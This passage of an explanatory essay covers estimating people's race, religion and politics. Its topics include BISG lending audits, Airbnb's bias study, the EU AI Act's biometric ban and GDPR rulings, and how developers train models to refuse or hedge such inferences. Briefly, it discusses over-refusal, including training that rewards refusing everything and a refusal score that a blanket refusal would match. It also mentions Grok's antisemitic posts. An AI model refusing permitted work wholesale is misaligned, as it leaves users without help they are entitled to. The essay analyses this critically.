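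A study commissioned by lenders examined more than 8.2 million car loans and concluded that BISG identified a customer's race correctly only 25% of the time. Staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2015) cited internal CFPB documents showing that the method identified only about 19 of every 100 African-American applicants in a test. The staff, whom JD Supra's *The Regulatory Landscape for Indirect Auto Lenders After Ally* identifies as Republican, argued that such errors would make discrimination hard to prove. The Washington Times (2013) reported that Richard Cordray, the CFPB's director, had told senators that the method was "state of the art" and that investigators also used it in employment cases.

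BISG produces probabilities, so the figure of 19 in 100 depends on the cut-off used to turn them into labels. Imai and Khanna gave each Florida voter the most probable label and correctly identified 68 of every 100 Black voters. A stricter cut-off would identify fewer, but the probabilities would be just as accurate. An investigator who wants to know whether Black borrowers pay more can use the probabilities directly, without a cut-off.

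American Banker's *CFPB Overestimates Potential Discrimination, Documents Show* raises a more serious complaint, reporting that the method often made disparities look larger than they were. This can happen for the same reason the straight line overstated the gap in the invented city. If dealers in mostly Black neighbourhoods charge everyone more, perhaps because they have fewer competitors, an analysis based on where people live may attribute the whole difference to race. Reporting a lower and an upper estimate, as Elzayn and colleagues did for audits, would have shown this uncertainty.

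A regulator can estimate that a lender overcharged Black borrowers without knowing which borrowers are Black, but it has to send each refund to a particular person. Better statistics cannot solve this problem. American Banker warned that some of Ally's money could go to white borrowers. One remedy is to write to everyone who paid a high markup and let them state their own race. That adds paperwork, and some people won't reply, but refunds don't depend on anyone's surname.

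### What Airbnb hosts see

Airbnb started Project Lighthouse in 2020 to find out whether hosts were turning guests away because of their race. Hosts see a guest's first name and usually, at some point, a photograph. The project therefore measures the race someone would probably assign to a guest from those two things, called perceived race, rather than the race the guest would report. An outside partner did the labelling, under privacy protections.

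This design avoids a weakness of BISG. If a guest who identifies as Latina looks white to most people, labelling her white is an error in a study of tax audits but correct in a study of how hosts react to her profile. Lockhart and colleagues made the same point about names and journal editors.

Airbnb's main measure is the booking success rate, which it defines as how often guests get a confirmed reservation after they click "Reserve". Fortune's *Airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022) reports that in a random sample of 750,000 requests from 2021, the rate was 94.1% for guests perceived as white, 93.4% for those perceived as Asian or Latino, and 91.4% for those perceived as Black. By 2023, according to Skift, it had risen to 96.2% for white guests and 94.8% for Black guests, narrowing the gap from 2.7 points to 1.4.

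The progress seems smaller when measured by failed bookings. In 2021, Black guests' requests failed 8.6% of the time and white guests' 5.9%, so Black guests' requests were 46% more likely to fail. In 2023, they were still 37% more likely to fail (5.2% against 3.8%).

Airbnb (2024) partly credits the narrowing of the gap to its own changes, including one to when hosts see guests' photographs. The published rates don't show how much each change helped. They also leave out people who never clicked "Reserve" because they expected a refusal, and some of the remaining gap may have causes other than hosts' prejudice, such as differences in how many reviews guests have. Still, Airbnb had to label people by race to find the gap and to know that it had narrowed.

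### The retreat from disparate impact

The audit study found disparate impact, the American legal term for when a policy does not mention race but harms one race more. For decades, lenders could be liable for such a policy if it had no legitimate business justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Estimates of race were useful to regulators largely because of this rule.

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. A year later, the CFPB removed it from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them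 opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. In August, the FTC also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

The CFPB argues that the law forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and that this phrase does not refer to a policy's effects. Supporters also distrust the statistics. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) welcomes the end of the bureau's reliance on tools that find "unintended bias" without demonstrating its cause. They have a point, since a gap in interest rates does not show what caused it. However, Elzayn and colleagues could look for the cause of the audit gap only after measuring it, and they found a policy choice that nobody had made with race in mind. A law against only intentional discrimination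 would probably not cover that choice.

The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and a group of community developers sued over the rule in October 2026. Rouzer (2026) announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which helps represent the plaintiffs. The lawsuit is the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

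The changes Rouzer describes don't forbid lenders from estimating borrowers' race, but they give lenders less reason to do it. This matters most for car loans and other credit where nobody records race. Mortgage lenders still have records of race, and the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact remain in place, as KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes. As federal agencies withdraw, enforcement will depend more on states and private lawsuits. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules.

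Those rules face challenges too. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the association filed its lawsuit in September 2026. The association argues that lenders could comply only by making decisions with race in mind, which federal law forbids. Lenders might therefore worry that estimating race and ignoring it will each create evidence against them, in different courts.

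### Objections to estimating race

Researchers in the audit study estimated taxpayers' race without their consent. Asking 148 million people was impractical, and letting people opt out could have distorted the result. Nissenbaum's theory allows a new flow of information if it serves the people affected, and Black taxpayers who were audited too often had an obvious interest in the result. This argument supports a study that publishes only averages, but it would not justify giving each taxpayer's estimated race probabilities to the officials who choose whom to audit.

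A stolen file of those probabilities could help someone find members of a minority. Deleting the file reduces the danger but doesn't eliminate it, because anyone with the names and addresses can calculate the probabilities again from public tables. A thief would therefore gain little more from the file than from the names and addresses. Airbnb's labels are more sensitive in this respect, because they contain judgments that nobody could reproduce from public tables.

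The institution may also be tempted to reuse the estimates. A lender that has estimated its customers' race to check its prices for discrimination could use the estimates to target advertisements or, as the mortgage bankers fear, to adjust individual decisions so that its totals look better. A promise to use the estimates only for checking offers little protection if the staff who set prices can open the file.

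Some critics object to the racial categories these studies use. Elzayn and colleagues counted multiracial people and all Hispanic people as non-Black, and gave each married couple filing jointly the race of one spouse. Sorting people this way can make the categories seem more natural than they are. The usual reply is that people discriminate by crude categories, so a study has to use them to detect discrimination. That reply is strongest for Project Lighthouse, which claims only to measure how guests look to others, and weaker when an institution starts to treat the estimates as facts about its customers.

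### Safeguards that an assistant could suggest

Suppose an analyst at a credit union asks an AI assistant to "add a race column" to a spreadsheet of car loans, to check whether Black borrowers pay higher interest. The purpose is legitimate, but the column is unnecessary and would put a racial label beside every borrower's name. The assistant could instead write a program that runs on the credit union's own computers, so that the assistant never sees the names. The program would calculate race probabilities for each borrower, use them to make a lower and an upper estimate of the gap in interest rates, and then delete the probabilities. It should not report results for a branch that made only three loans, because an average over three people reveals a lot about each of them.

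The assistant could also suggest dividing access to the data among different people. In the audit study, Treasury economists matched the tax and voter records behind a firewall, left out party and voting history, and gave the rest of the team only anonymised results. At a credit union, someone who does not approve loans could run the program on a file in which random numbers replace the account numbers.

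The analyst should test the estimates on people whose race is known. The credit union's mortgage applicants would be a convenient sample, although they may differ from car borrowers. If BISG gives too low a probability for Black applicants in wealthy neighbourhoods, as Argyle and Barber's results suggest it might, the analyst can correct the probabilities before using them on the car loans.

A university researcher would normally need approval from an ethics board. A credit union may not have such a board, but the assistant can ask who else has reviewed the plan and what the credit union will do if it finds a racial gap. The assistant can also ask which country's law applies, since the European Union allows the use of sensitive data to detect bias only under strict conditions.

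An assistant can't verify the answers, and a dishonest user could accept every suggestion and then remove the line of code that deletes the probabilities. The suggestions still help an honest analyst, who may have asked for a column only out of habit from working in spreadsheets. If the analyst rejects the program and insists on a label beside each name, the assistant should ask what the names are for, because the average interest rate can be calculated without them.

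## The European Union's ban on sorting people by biometric data

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans systems that infer people's race, religion or politics from their faces, voices or other biometric data. It does not ban inferring these traits from names or posts. Those inferences fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older law that restricts them but permits some.

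The ban, in Article 5(1)(g), took effect on 2 February 2025. Authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of articles by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million.

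### What the ban covers

Article 5(1)(g) forbids offering or using "biometric categorisation systems" that sort individual people by their biometric data in order to infer certain traits. The listed traits are race, religion or philosophical belief, politics, membership of a trade union, sexual orientation and sex life. The ban applies only when a system meets every part of this definition. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain each part, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

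A biometric categorisation system is one whose purpose is to assign people to categories using their biometric data. Other rules cover systems that identify people. The definition also excludes features that are a technically necessary part of another commercial service, such as a filter that shows shoppers how a product would look on them.

The ban applies only to systems that categorise people individually, so it does not cover software that characterises a whole group without looking at individuals. The Commission's examples of individual categorisation include software that estimates age, gender and ethnicity from features such as height and skin colour to count demographics. The Future of Privacy Forum instead gives these estimates as an example of group analysis. The Commission's reading makes more sense, because a program that counts people by ethnicity usually has to label each person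 first.

Biometric data are personal data that come from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice, walk or typing rhythm. Clothes and accessories don't count as such characteristics. The GDPR limits the term to data that can confirm who a person is, but the AI Act does not.

Finally, the system must be meant to infer one of the listed traits. It doesn't have to succeed, since the Commission's examples include systems that are merely claimed to deduce race or religion. So the ban doesn't depend on whether faces reveal people's politics, which is disputed.

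| The Commission says the ban covers | The Commission says the ban does not cover |
|---|---|
| Deducing race from a voice | Sorting people by skin or eye colour |
| Deducing religion from a face or tattoo | Sorting people by scarves or crosses they wear |
| Inferring politics from the faces in users' photos, to target messages | Sorting people by their social media activity |

Some of these distinctions are odd. The ban doesn't cover a program that infers Christianity from a cross on a chain, but it apparently covers one that infers it from a tattooed cross. Allowing skin colour but not race matches what most of the blind people Bennett and colleagues interviewed wanted from image descriptions. It also makes the ban easy to get around, because a shop that sorts its customers by skin colour gets much of the information that race labels would provide.

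The article lists race but not ethnic origin, while the GDPR lists both. A court would probably treat a label such as "Uyghur" as covered, but the guidelines do not make this clear.

The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. Developers may need to label faces by ethnicity to check that their training images represent every group. Police may sort images of suspected child abuse by features such as age, scars and hair colour to help identify victims. The AI Act as a whole also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and systems developed and used only for scientific research, which would probably include those in experiments like Kosinski's. Releasing a model as open source does not exempt it from the ban.

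### A photo, a voice, a list and some posts

Suppose a recruitment agency in Lyon asks an assistant to work out job applicants' race and religion from four kinds of evidence.

The first is a photograph. If the assistant infers an applicant's race from her face, the agency has probably broken the ban, but if it infers her religion from a headscarf or a picture on the wall behind her, it has used no biometric data. A vision-language model processes the whole image at once, so neither the agency nor the developer may be able to tell which cue led to the answer. In Huang and colleagues' test, LLaVA seems to have based many of its guesses about religion on faces.

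The second is a voice clip. The Commission lists inferring race from the sound of the applicant's voice as an example of a banned use, and her accent would presumably count as part of that sound. But if she mentions that she can't work during Friday prayers, a transcript would reveal her religion just as well as the recording. Under the guidelines, written text is not biometric data, so an inference from her words alone would be lawful under this article.

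The third and fourth are a list of applicants' names and a set of their posts. Neither is biometric data, so the ban does not apply, however accurate the inference or harmful its use. (A different ban in Article 5 might apply if the police used such evidence to predict who would commit a crime, based solely on profiling.)

The ban therefore covers inferring political views from profile pictures but not from Reddit comments, even though GPT-4o did better with the comments than Kosinski's model did with the pictures.

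### How data protection law reaches names and posts

Unless an exception applies, the GDPR prohibits processing special-category data, which include data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions and religious beliefs. The Court of Justice has interpreted "revealing" broadly in two rulings.

The first, case C-184/20 (2022), came from Lithuania, where an anti-corruption law required certain people to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. The head of a publicly funded body refused to file a declaration. Readers can usually work out a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name, so the court held that publishing the name counts as processing special-category data.

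In the second, C-252/21 (2023), Meta challenged a German order over how it combined Facebook accounts with records of users' visits to other websites and apps, some of which related to sensitive traits. The court held that processing which allows such traits to be revealed counts as processing special-category data, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. The court said this applies even if the information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it.

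The rule therefore applies even when the guess is wrong. If Grok had called a woman in the EU Jewish because of her supposed surname, xAI could not have defended itself by pointing out that her name tag read "Nielsen".

The recruitment agency would be creating special-category data about every applicant on its list. It would need an exception, such as the applicant's explicit consent or the fact that the applicant had clearly made the trait public. Someone who posts "I'm a Methodist" has clearly made her religion public, but someone who posts recipes for Ramadan has not necessarily done so. Fines under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

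Taken literally, the two rulings are too broad. Most lists of European names reveal something about somebody's ethnicity or religion, so a tennis club could hardly keep a membership list without asking every member for explicit consent. It would be more workable to treat names as special-category data only when somebody uses them to infer a trait, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the court's view that a company's aim doesn't matter.

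### Private users and the companies that serve them

The passenger who asks an assistant about a stranger on a train probably breaks neither the AI Act nor the GDPR. The AI Act places no duties on people who use a system for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and the GDPR has a similar exemption for personal and household activities.

Both exemptions end when the activity stops being personal. They would not protect a manager who asks whether Daniel Roth is Jewish before deciding on his promotion, or a freelance journalist researching a story. Publishing the answer can also end the GDPR exemption. In the 2003 *Lindqvist* case, a Swedish church volunteer had written about her colleagues on a web page, including one who had injured her foot. The Court of Justice, applying the law that preceded the GDPR, refused to treat the page as a private matter.

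The exemptions cover only the user, so the company that runs the assistant still has its own duties. The European Commission expects developers of general-purpose systems to take feasible steps against foreseeable misuse. For bans that depend on a specific purpose, including this one, it accepts that a developer often can't know how a customer will use the system. The developer may then have to rely mainly on instructions and terms of use. Several developers' policies now contain similar bans. A developer must also act if it learns that a customer is breaking the ban, but should not monitor everything its customers do.

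Under the GDPR, responsibility depends on who decides why and how to process the data. If the recruitment agency sends applicants' names to an assistant under a business contract, the agency is usually the one that needs an exception. A company that offers an assistant to the public makes more of these decisions itself. If its assistant guesses a user's politics from their chats and saves the guess, the company is storing special-category data and will probably need the user's explicit consent.

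### Using sensitive data to look for bias

EU law also has to allow checks for discrimination, such as the American studies of tax audits and lending. The AI Act originally allowed only developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to process special-category data for this purpose. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, has extended the permission.

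The part of the package that deals with AI is now law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026, came into force three days later. It left Article 5(1)(g) unchanged. Its new Article 4a lets developers and professional users of any AI system process special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. They must meet six conditions:

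- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- They limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- They control and document access to the data.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- They delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- They record why they needed the data.

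In January 2026, EU data protection bodies recommended keeping the "strictly necessary" test, according to the National Law Review, and the final law keeps it.

A European bank could use this permission to test whether its credit-scoring model disadvantages an ethnic minority. Since inferring a trait is a form of processing, the permission presumably covers estimates as well as customers' own answers. But it applies only to bias in AI systems, so a lender that wanted to check markups chosen by car dealers, as in the Ally case, would need some other legal basis.

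The rule on other parties may cause more trouble. It might forbid arrangements like Airbnb's, in which an outside partner labeled guests by perceived race. It might also stop the bank from pasting a spreadsheet of customers' ethnicities into another company's assistant. A program that runs on the bank's own computers, like the one for the credit union, would avoid that problem.

The other part of the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, is still a proposal. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the states want to keep the current definition of personal data and clarify the rules on pseudonymisation, which means making data harder to link to a person. They must now negotiate with the European Parliament.

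The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, would also have created an exception for special-category data that remain in an AI system's data despite efforts to keep them out. If removing them took disproportionate effort, the developer would have to stop the system from using them in its answers. The exception would help companies that train models on web pages that contain people's opinions and beliefs, but it would not permit an assistant to tell a user what a named person believes.

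### The case that the ban is too narrow

In 2021 the EU's data protection bodies called for a much wider ban, covering any automated recognition of human features in places open to the public. Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge priority to human rights in AI Act implementation* reports that Privacy International, Amnesty International, European Digital Rights and other groups later pressed the Commission to use its guidelines to prevent unlawful mass biometric surveillance.

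The most worrying gap is the exception for the police. Article 5(1)(g) exempts the "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The Commission treats this as part of the exception for lawfully acquired datasets, and its examples concern searches for abuse victims and suspects. But a police force could argue that the phrase is a separate exception, which would let it sort people in camera footage by race, including with a system like the "Uyghur alarm".

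A separate EU directive on police data would still forbid using such a system for profiling that leads to discrimination based on race, religion or political opinions. Where the AI Act does not ban biometric categorisation by sensitive traits, it classes it as high-risk, so these systems will have to meet requirements such as human oversight. But the Digital Omnibus has delayed the requirements for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For now, a police force that relied on the exception would face neither the ban nor those requirements.

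The national security exclusion leaves another gap, because an intelligence agency could use a system that the police could not. The ban also covers systems offered or used in the EU, so it does not clearly stop a European company from building an ethnicity detector and selling it only to police forces abroad.

### The case that it is too broad or unclear

A biometric categorisation system is defined by its purpose, which is to categorise people. Companies that make general-purpose models find this definition hard to apply, because an assistant that can discuss any photograph has no single purpose. The European Commission says that the bans still apply to general-purpose systems, but that they should be interpreted narrowly because they carry the highest fines.

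The rules are hard to apply when a user asks an assistant to guess their own ethnicity from a selfie. The GDPR allows the processing of sensitive data with explicit consent, but Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act has no exception for consent. The user is exempt as a private individual, but the company might be liable for offering a system that makes the guess. The Future of Privacy Forum wants further guidance on cases where the GDPR would allow what the AI Act forbids. Until then, a cautious company may refuse to let its assistant describe faces at all, which would harm blind users most.

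Lawmakers were clearer about developers' duties in the Digital Omnibus, which added two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent and one on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. A developer breaks them if its system is intended to produce such material, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly does so and lacks reasonable safeguards, which may include training the model to refuse. Article 5(1)(g) contains no such test, so developers have only the Commission's non-binding advice on how much they must do.

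The Omnibus should at least make enforcement more consistent for the largest assistants. It makes the AI Office, part of the Commission, the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. National authorities still supervise business customers, so the AI Office would supervise the assistant's developer and a French authority would supervise the agency in Lyon.

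### Sensitive inferences under US state law

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR, but many states have passed general privacy laws, and some explicitly cover inferences. Unlike the FTC's orders against Mobilewalla and Gravy, these laws apply to every company above a certain size.

Colorado's rules come closest to the European court's approach. They define "sensitive data inferences" as inferences that a company draws from personal data and uses to indicate traits such as ethnic origin or religious belief. In one of their examples, a company uses location data to infer that someone visited a mosque and is therefore Muslim. A company generally needs consent for such inferences, with a narrow exception for some that it deletes within 24 hours.

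California also protects information that reveals racial or ethnic origin or religious beliefs, but it puts more of the burden on consumers, who can tell a business to limit how it uses the information. This right applies only if the business collects or processes the information to infer characteristics about the consumer, whereas the Court of Justice considers a company's purpose irrelevant.

Unlike the AI Act, neither state treats a face differently from a name, and neither forbids these inferences outright. Their lists of sensitive traits also leave out political opinions, so labeling someone a "Likely Republican Voter" does not by itself mean a broker has created sensitive data in either state.

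## How developers write the rules and train models to follow them

The law lets developers decide how to handle many requests to infer someone's religion or politics, especially outside Europe. Developers write two kinds of rules for these requests. A usage policy is part of the customer's contract and limits what the customer may do with the model. A behaviour specification describes how the model should respond, and the developer trains the model to follow it. A customer can break the usage policy with a request that the model has no reason to refuse, such as fixing a formula in a spreadsheet that turns out to be a police watch list.

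### From refusing to hedging

OpenAI trained GPT-4V, released in 2023, to refuse requests to identify people in pictures, state sensitive traits such as their age or race, or make ungrounded inferences about them. The model's system card, a safety report that a developer publishes with a model, illustrates ungrounded inferences with questions about a photograph such as "what job does she have?" and "who is more dangerous?" Outside testers had found that early versions often produced stereotypes when asked to choose between options and explain the choice.

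OpenAI added refusals to state race mainly because even a tool that was equally accurate across groups could harm some groups more than others, depending on how people used it. In OpenAI's tests, the model recognised race, gender and age about equally well across groups. OpenAI called its refusal of ungrounded inferences "a conservative approach" and hoped that later models could answer questions about people in low-risk contexts.

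OpenAI trained the model to refuse prompts from its red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave before its release. Reviewers checked the examples used for training. For a photo with the question "What is this person's personality type?", the desired response was "I'm sorry, I can't help with that."

After this training, GPT-4V refused 100% of the requests for ungrounded inferences in OpenAI's test. A model that refused every question about a picture would have got the same score, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI also measured the style of the refusals, counting only short ones as correct, and the share with the correct style rose from 7.5% to 50%. A refusal that explained why a photo can't show someone's personality might well have counted as a failure, although it would have been more useful to the person asking.

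GPT-4o, which could listen and speak, came out the following year. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) divides inferences from a speaker's voice into ungrounded inference and what it calls sensitive trait attribution.

| | Ungrounded inference | Sensitive trait attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The audio alone could not settle the question | The audio alone could plausibly settle it |
| Traits | Race, religious beliefs, political attributes, intelligence, occupation | Accent, nationality |
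| Intended response | Refuse | Give a hedged answer |
| Example | Refuse to say how intelligent a speaker is | "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent" |

OpenAI trained the model to make this distinction in post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a general language model how to respond. An early version handled 60% of requests correctly, and the released version handled 84%.

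Readers cannot tell from a single score which mistakes remained. If the test had equal numbers of both kinds of question, a model would score 84% if it refused every ungrounded request but answered only 68% of the accent questions well, or if those two rates were swapped. For requests to identify a speaker, OpenAI reported the two kinds of error separately. Correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%, and correct answers, for example about who first said a famous line, rose from 70% to 83%. The released model still failed to answer about one in six of the requests it should have answered.

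The distinction is better than refusing everything, though OpenAI's list of traits is debatable. An accent is better evidence of where someone learned to speak than of their nationality. It can also indicate ethnicity, so telling a user that a speaker uses African American English reveals most of what the assistant would withhold by refusing to name the speaker's race.

A rule against ungrounded inference has a more serious limitation. It prevents false conclusions, but a police force hunting for members of a minority gains most from correct ones. GPT-4o's results showed that Reddit users' comments give some basis for inferring their party, so the rule would not clearly forbid that inference. As models get better at finding clues, more of their inferences will have a basis, and the rule will prevent fewer of them.

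### What the Model Spec covers

OpenAI has since replaced both models. Its general rules for how its models should behave are in a public document, the Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives each instruction a level of authority. At the top are root rules, which nobody outside the company can override. Next are instructions from OpenAI's system messages, then from the businesses that build on its models, then from users. At the bottom are guidelines, which a model can set aside if the context suggests that the user wants something else.

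Privacy is a root rule. Models must not respond to requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. For public figures, they may give information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. The examples mostly concern contact details. A model should give the office number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal mobile number, and it should not compile the home addresses and credit card numbers of a company's employees.

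All of those facts exist somewhere, and the rule covers whether the model should pass them on. It does not address guesses, such as whether Daniel Roth is Jewish. A model would have to reason by analogy that a correct guess could expose Roth as much as a leaked record would, much as the EU's Court of Justice treats information that reveals a trait indirectly like information that states it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version as covering every reason for which the company wants its models to refuse. A refusal to guess someone's religion would then have to rest on one of the general rules.

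Another root rule makes the position less clear. Models should comply with limited requests to translate, classify or otherwise transform text that the user has supplied, even if the text is sensitive. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, which the model should produce.

If the user also wants a column with each graduate's likely religion, that is a kind of classifying, but OpenAI limits the exception to material drawn from the user's own input, and the directory doesn't list anyone's religion. Leaving the column out fits OpenAI's reasoning better. OpenAI allows transformations because people who already have the text gain little that they could misuse, but this column would give the user a list of likely Muslim graduates, which the directory doesn't provide.

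The Spec also has "red lines", including a rule that nobody should ever use OpenAI's models for persecution or mass surveillance. These would clearly cover a system for tracking Uyghurs, provided the model could recognise it as one.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Those people can include somebody outside the conversation, like Roth.

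In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the red lines unchanged in the new version and the levels of authority much the same. When OpenAI explains what root rules are for, it now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. Mowshowitz dislikes this change because it makes preventing physical harm less prominent.

The new version also has a section on memories, earlier conversations and information from other tools, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) considers the most interesting part for organisations. According to Mowshowitz, models should adapt to what they know about a user, silently or naturally where possible, without overgeneralising or revealing private information. Adapting silently is convenient when a user is vegetarian, but it is riskier when a model has inferred a user's ethnicity and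 adjusts its salary advice, as may have happened in Kearney and colleagues' experiments, because the user has no chance to correct a mistaken inference.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. People often ask questions that assume someone's ethnicity, religion or politics, such as "My new neighbour is obviously Muslim, so what can I cook for her?" An assistant can recommend a vegetarian dish and suggest asking the neighbour what she eats, without agreeing that she is Muslim.

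In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) notes that most of the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec are still defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### What customers agree to

Usage policies deal with trait inference more directly. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* and Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* use quite different wording.

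| Developer | Most relevant prohibitions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Classifying individuals by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, including by "inferring sensitive attributes" |
| Anthropic | Categorising people from biometric data to infer race, religion or political opinions; tracking people without their consent |
| Google | Using personal data or biometrics without legally required consent; tracking people without their consent |
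| Meta | Inferring private or sensitive information, including demographic information, without a legal right to do so |

OpenAI's clause goes well beyond the EU's ban on biometric categorisation because it also covers inferences from behaviour. (OpenAI separately reminds customers of the EU ban in *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements*.) Read literally, the clause forbids a researcher from labelling voters by religion, even to find out whether voters of one faith have too few polling stations. It might not cover a guess based only on a name, depending on whether a name counts as a "personal trait". OpenAI can grant exceptions to approved partners case by case, but that process is slow for a student with a small project.

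Anthropic's ban on biometric categorisation closely follows the EU's, so it does not cover inferences from names or posts. Other clauses cover some of these cases. Customers may not monitor people's online activities or associations without consent, even by analysing data collected earlier, so scoring visa holders' old posts for sympathy with Hamas would break the policy. Customers also may not discriminate by race, religion, caste or other listed attributes, but the list does not mention political views.

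Anthropic exempts journalism and aggregated or anonymised analysis from the surveillance section of its policy, unless someone uses them for purposes that section prohibits. An audit that reports only average interest rates by race should be acceptable under that section. The exemption covers only that section, so a newspaper that obtained people's private data unlawfully could not rely on it.

Meta's rule depends on the law where the user is, so the same inference may be allowed in one country and forbidden in another. An earlier version for Llama 3, shown on Meta's developer site, required the "rights and consents" that the law demands. Meta also considers requests from researchers and government agencies for prohibited uses.

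Governments can get special terms from other developers too. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's legal powers if it thinks the safeguards are adequate. OpenAI requires customers to get its approval for law enforcement and intelligence uses, and forbids them to automate important migration decisions without human review. How well human review protects people depends on the reviewer's standards, and Rümeysa Öztürk lost her visa even though a person reviewed her case.

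*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports that of ten leading developers compared in 2023, only three disclosed how they enforced their usage policies and only two gave users any reason when enforcing them. Some developers now disclose more. Anthropic may warn customers, slow down their access or close their accounts. OpenAI lets people appeal, and Google combines automated detection with human review, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page.

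### From a written rule to a response

Before post-training, a language model has learned to continue text, and in plenty of the text on the internet, people infer someone's religion from their surname. A clause in a contract does not change what the model writes, so the developer has to train it to respond differently.

Developers can write example conversations in which the assistant follows the rule, then train the model to imitate them. The examples work best in pairs that differ only in whether the user asks for a guess about a person. If "Is Daniel Roth Jewish?" appears with a refusal to guess, "Where does the surname Roth come from?" should appear with a full answer. Otherwise the model may learn to avoid the subject of Jewish surnames altogether.

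The developer can also have the model produce several responses to the same prompt and have people, or another model, grade them. Training then makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI trained GPT-4V partly this way, using the preferences of human trainers.

The mix of training prompts affects what the model learns. Suppose the model should refuse 90% of the graded prompts. A model that refuses everything gets 90% right, while one that separates legitimate requests from bad ones with 85% accuracy on each kind gets only 85%. If training penalises every mistake equally, it will favour refusing everything. Developers can avoid this by including more legitimate requests or by penalising unnecessary refusals more heavily.

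After training, the developer can still change a model's behaviour with a system prompt. A genealogy company might use one to have an assistant discuss surnames in detail. System prompts are quick to write, but it is also easy to make mistakes in them. xAI, for example, blamed a few outdated instructions for Grok's antisemitic posts. The risk of such mistakes is one reason OpenAI has root rules, which its customers can't override. A separate program may also check a response and block it before the user sees it.

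Finally, the developer can monitor accounts. OpenAI says in the October 2025 Spec that a model often has too little context to recognise misuse of material a user uploads, so the company may instead block requests or look for unusual activity.

### One response for everyone who sends the message

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the values and character the company wants its Claude models to have. When Claude can't identify the user, the constitution suggests that it imagine all the people who might plausibly send the same message in the same setting and choose the response that would be best across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Claude can grant other requests even if most senders mean harm, because the answer would enable little harm or would greatly help the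 rest.

If the only choices are to answer or refuse, the reasoning is simple. Let q be the share of senders who would misuse the answer, H the harm that each of them would do, and B the benefit to each of the others. Answering is better when

(1 − q) × B > q × H.

If one in a hundred people who send a request would misuse the answer, answering is better unless a misuse does more than 99 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. Explaining the origin of a surname easily passes this test, but providing a list that leads a violent group to people's homes fails it.

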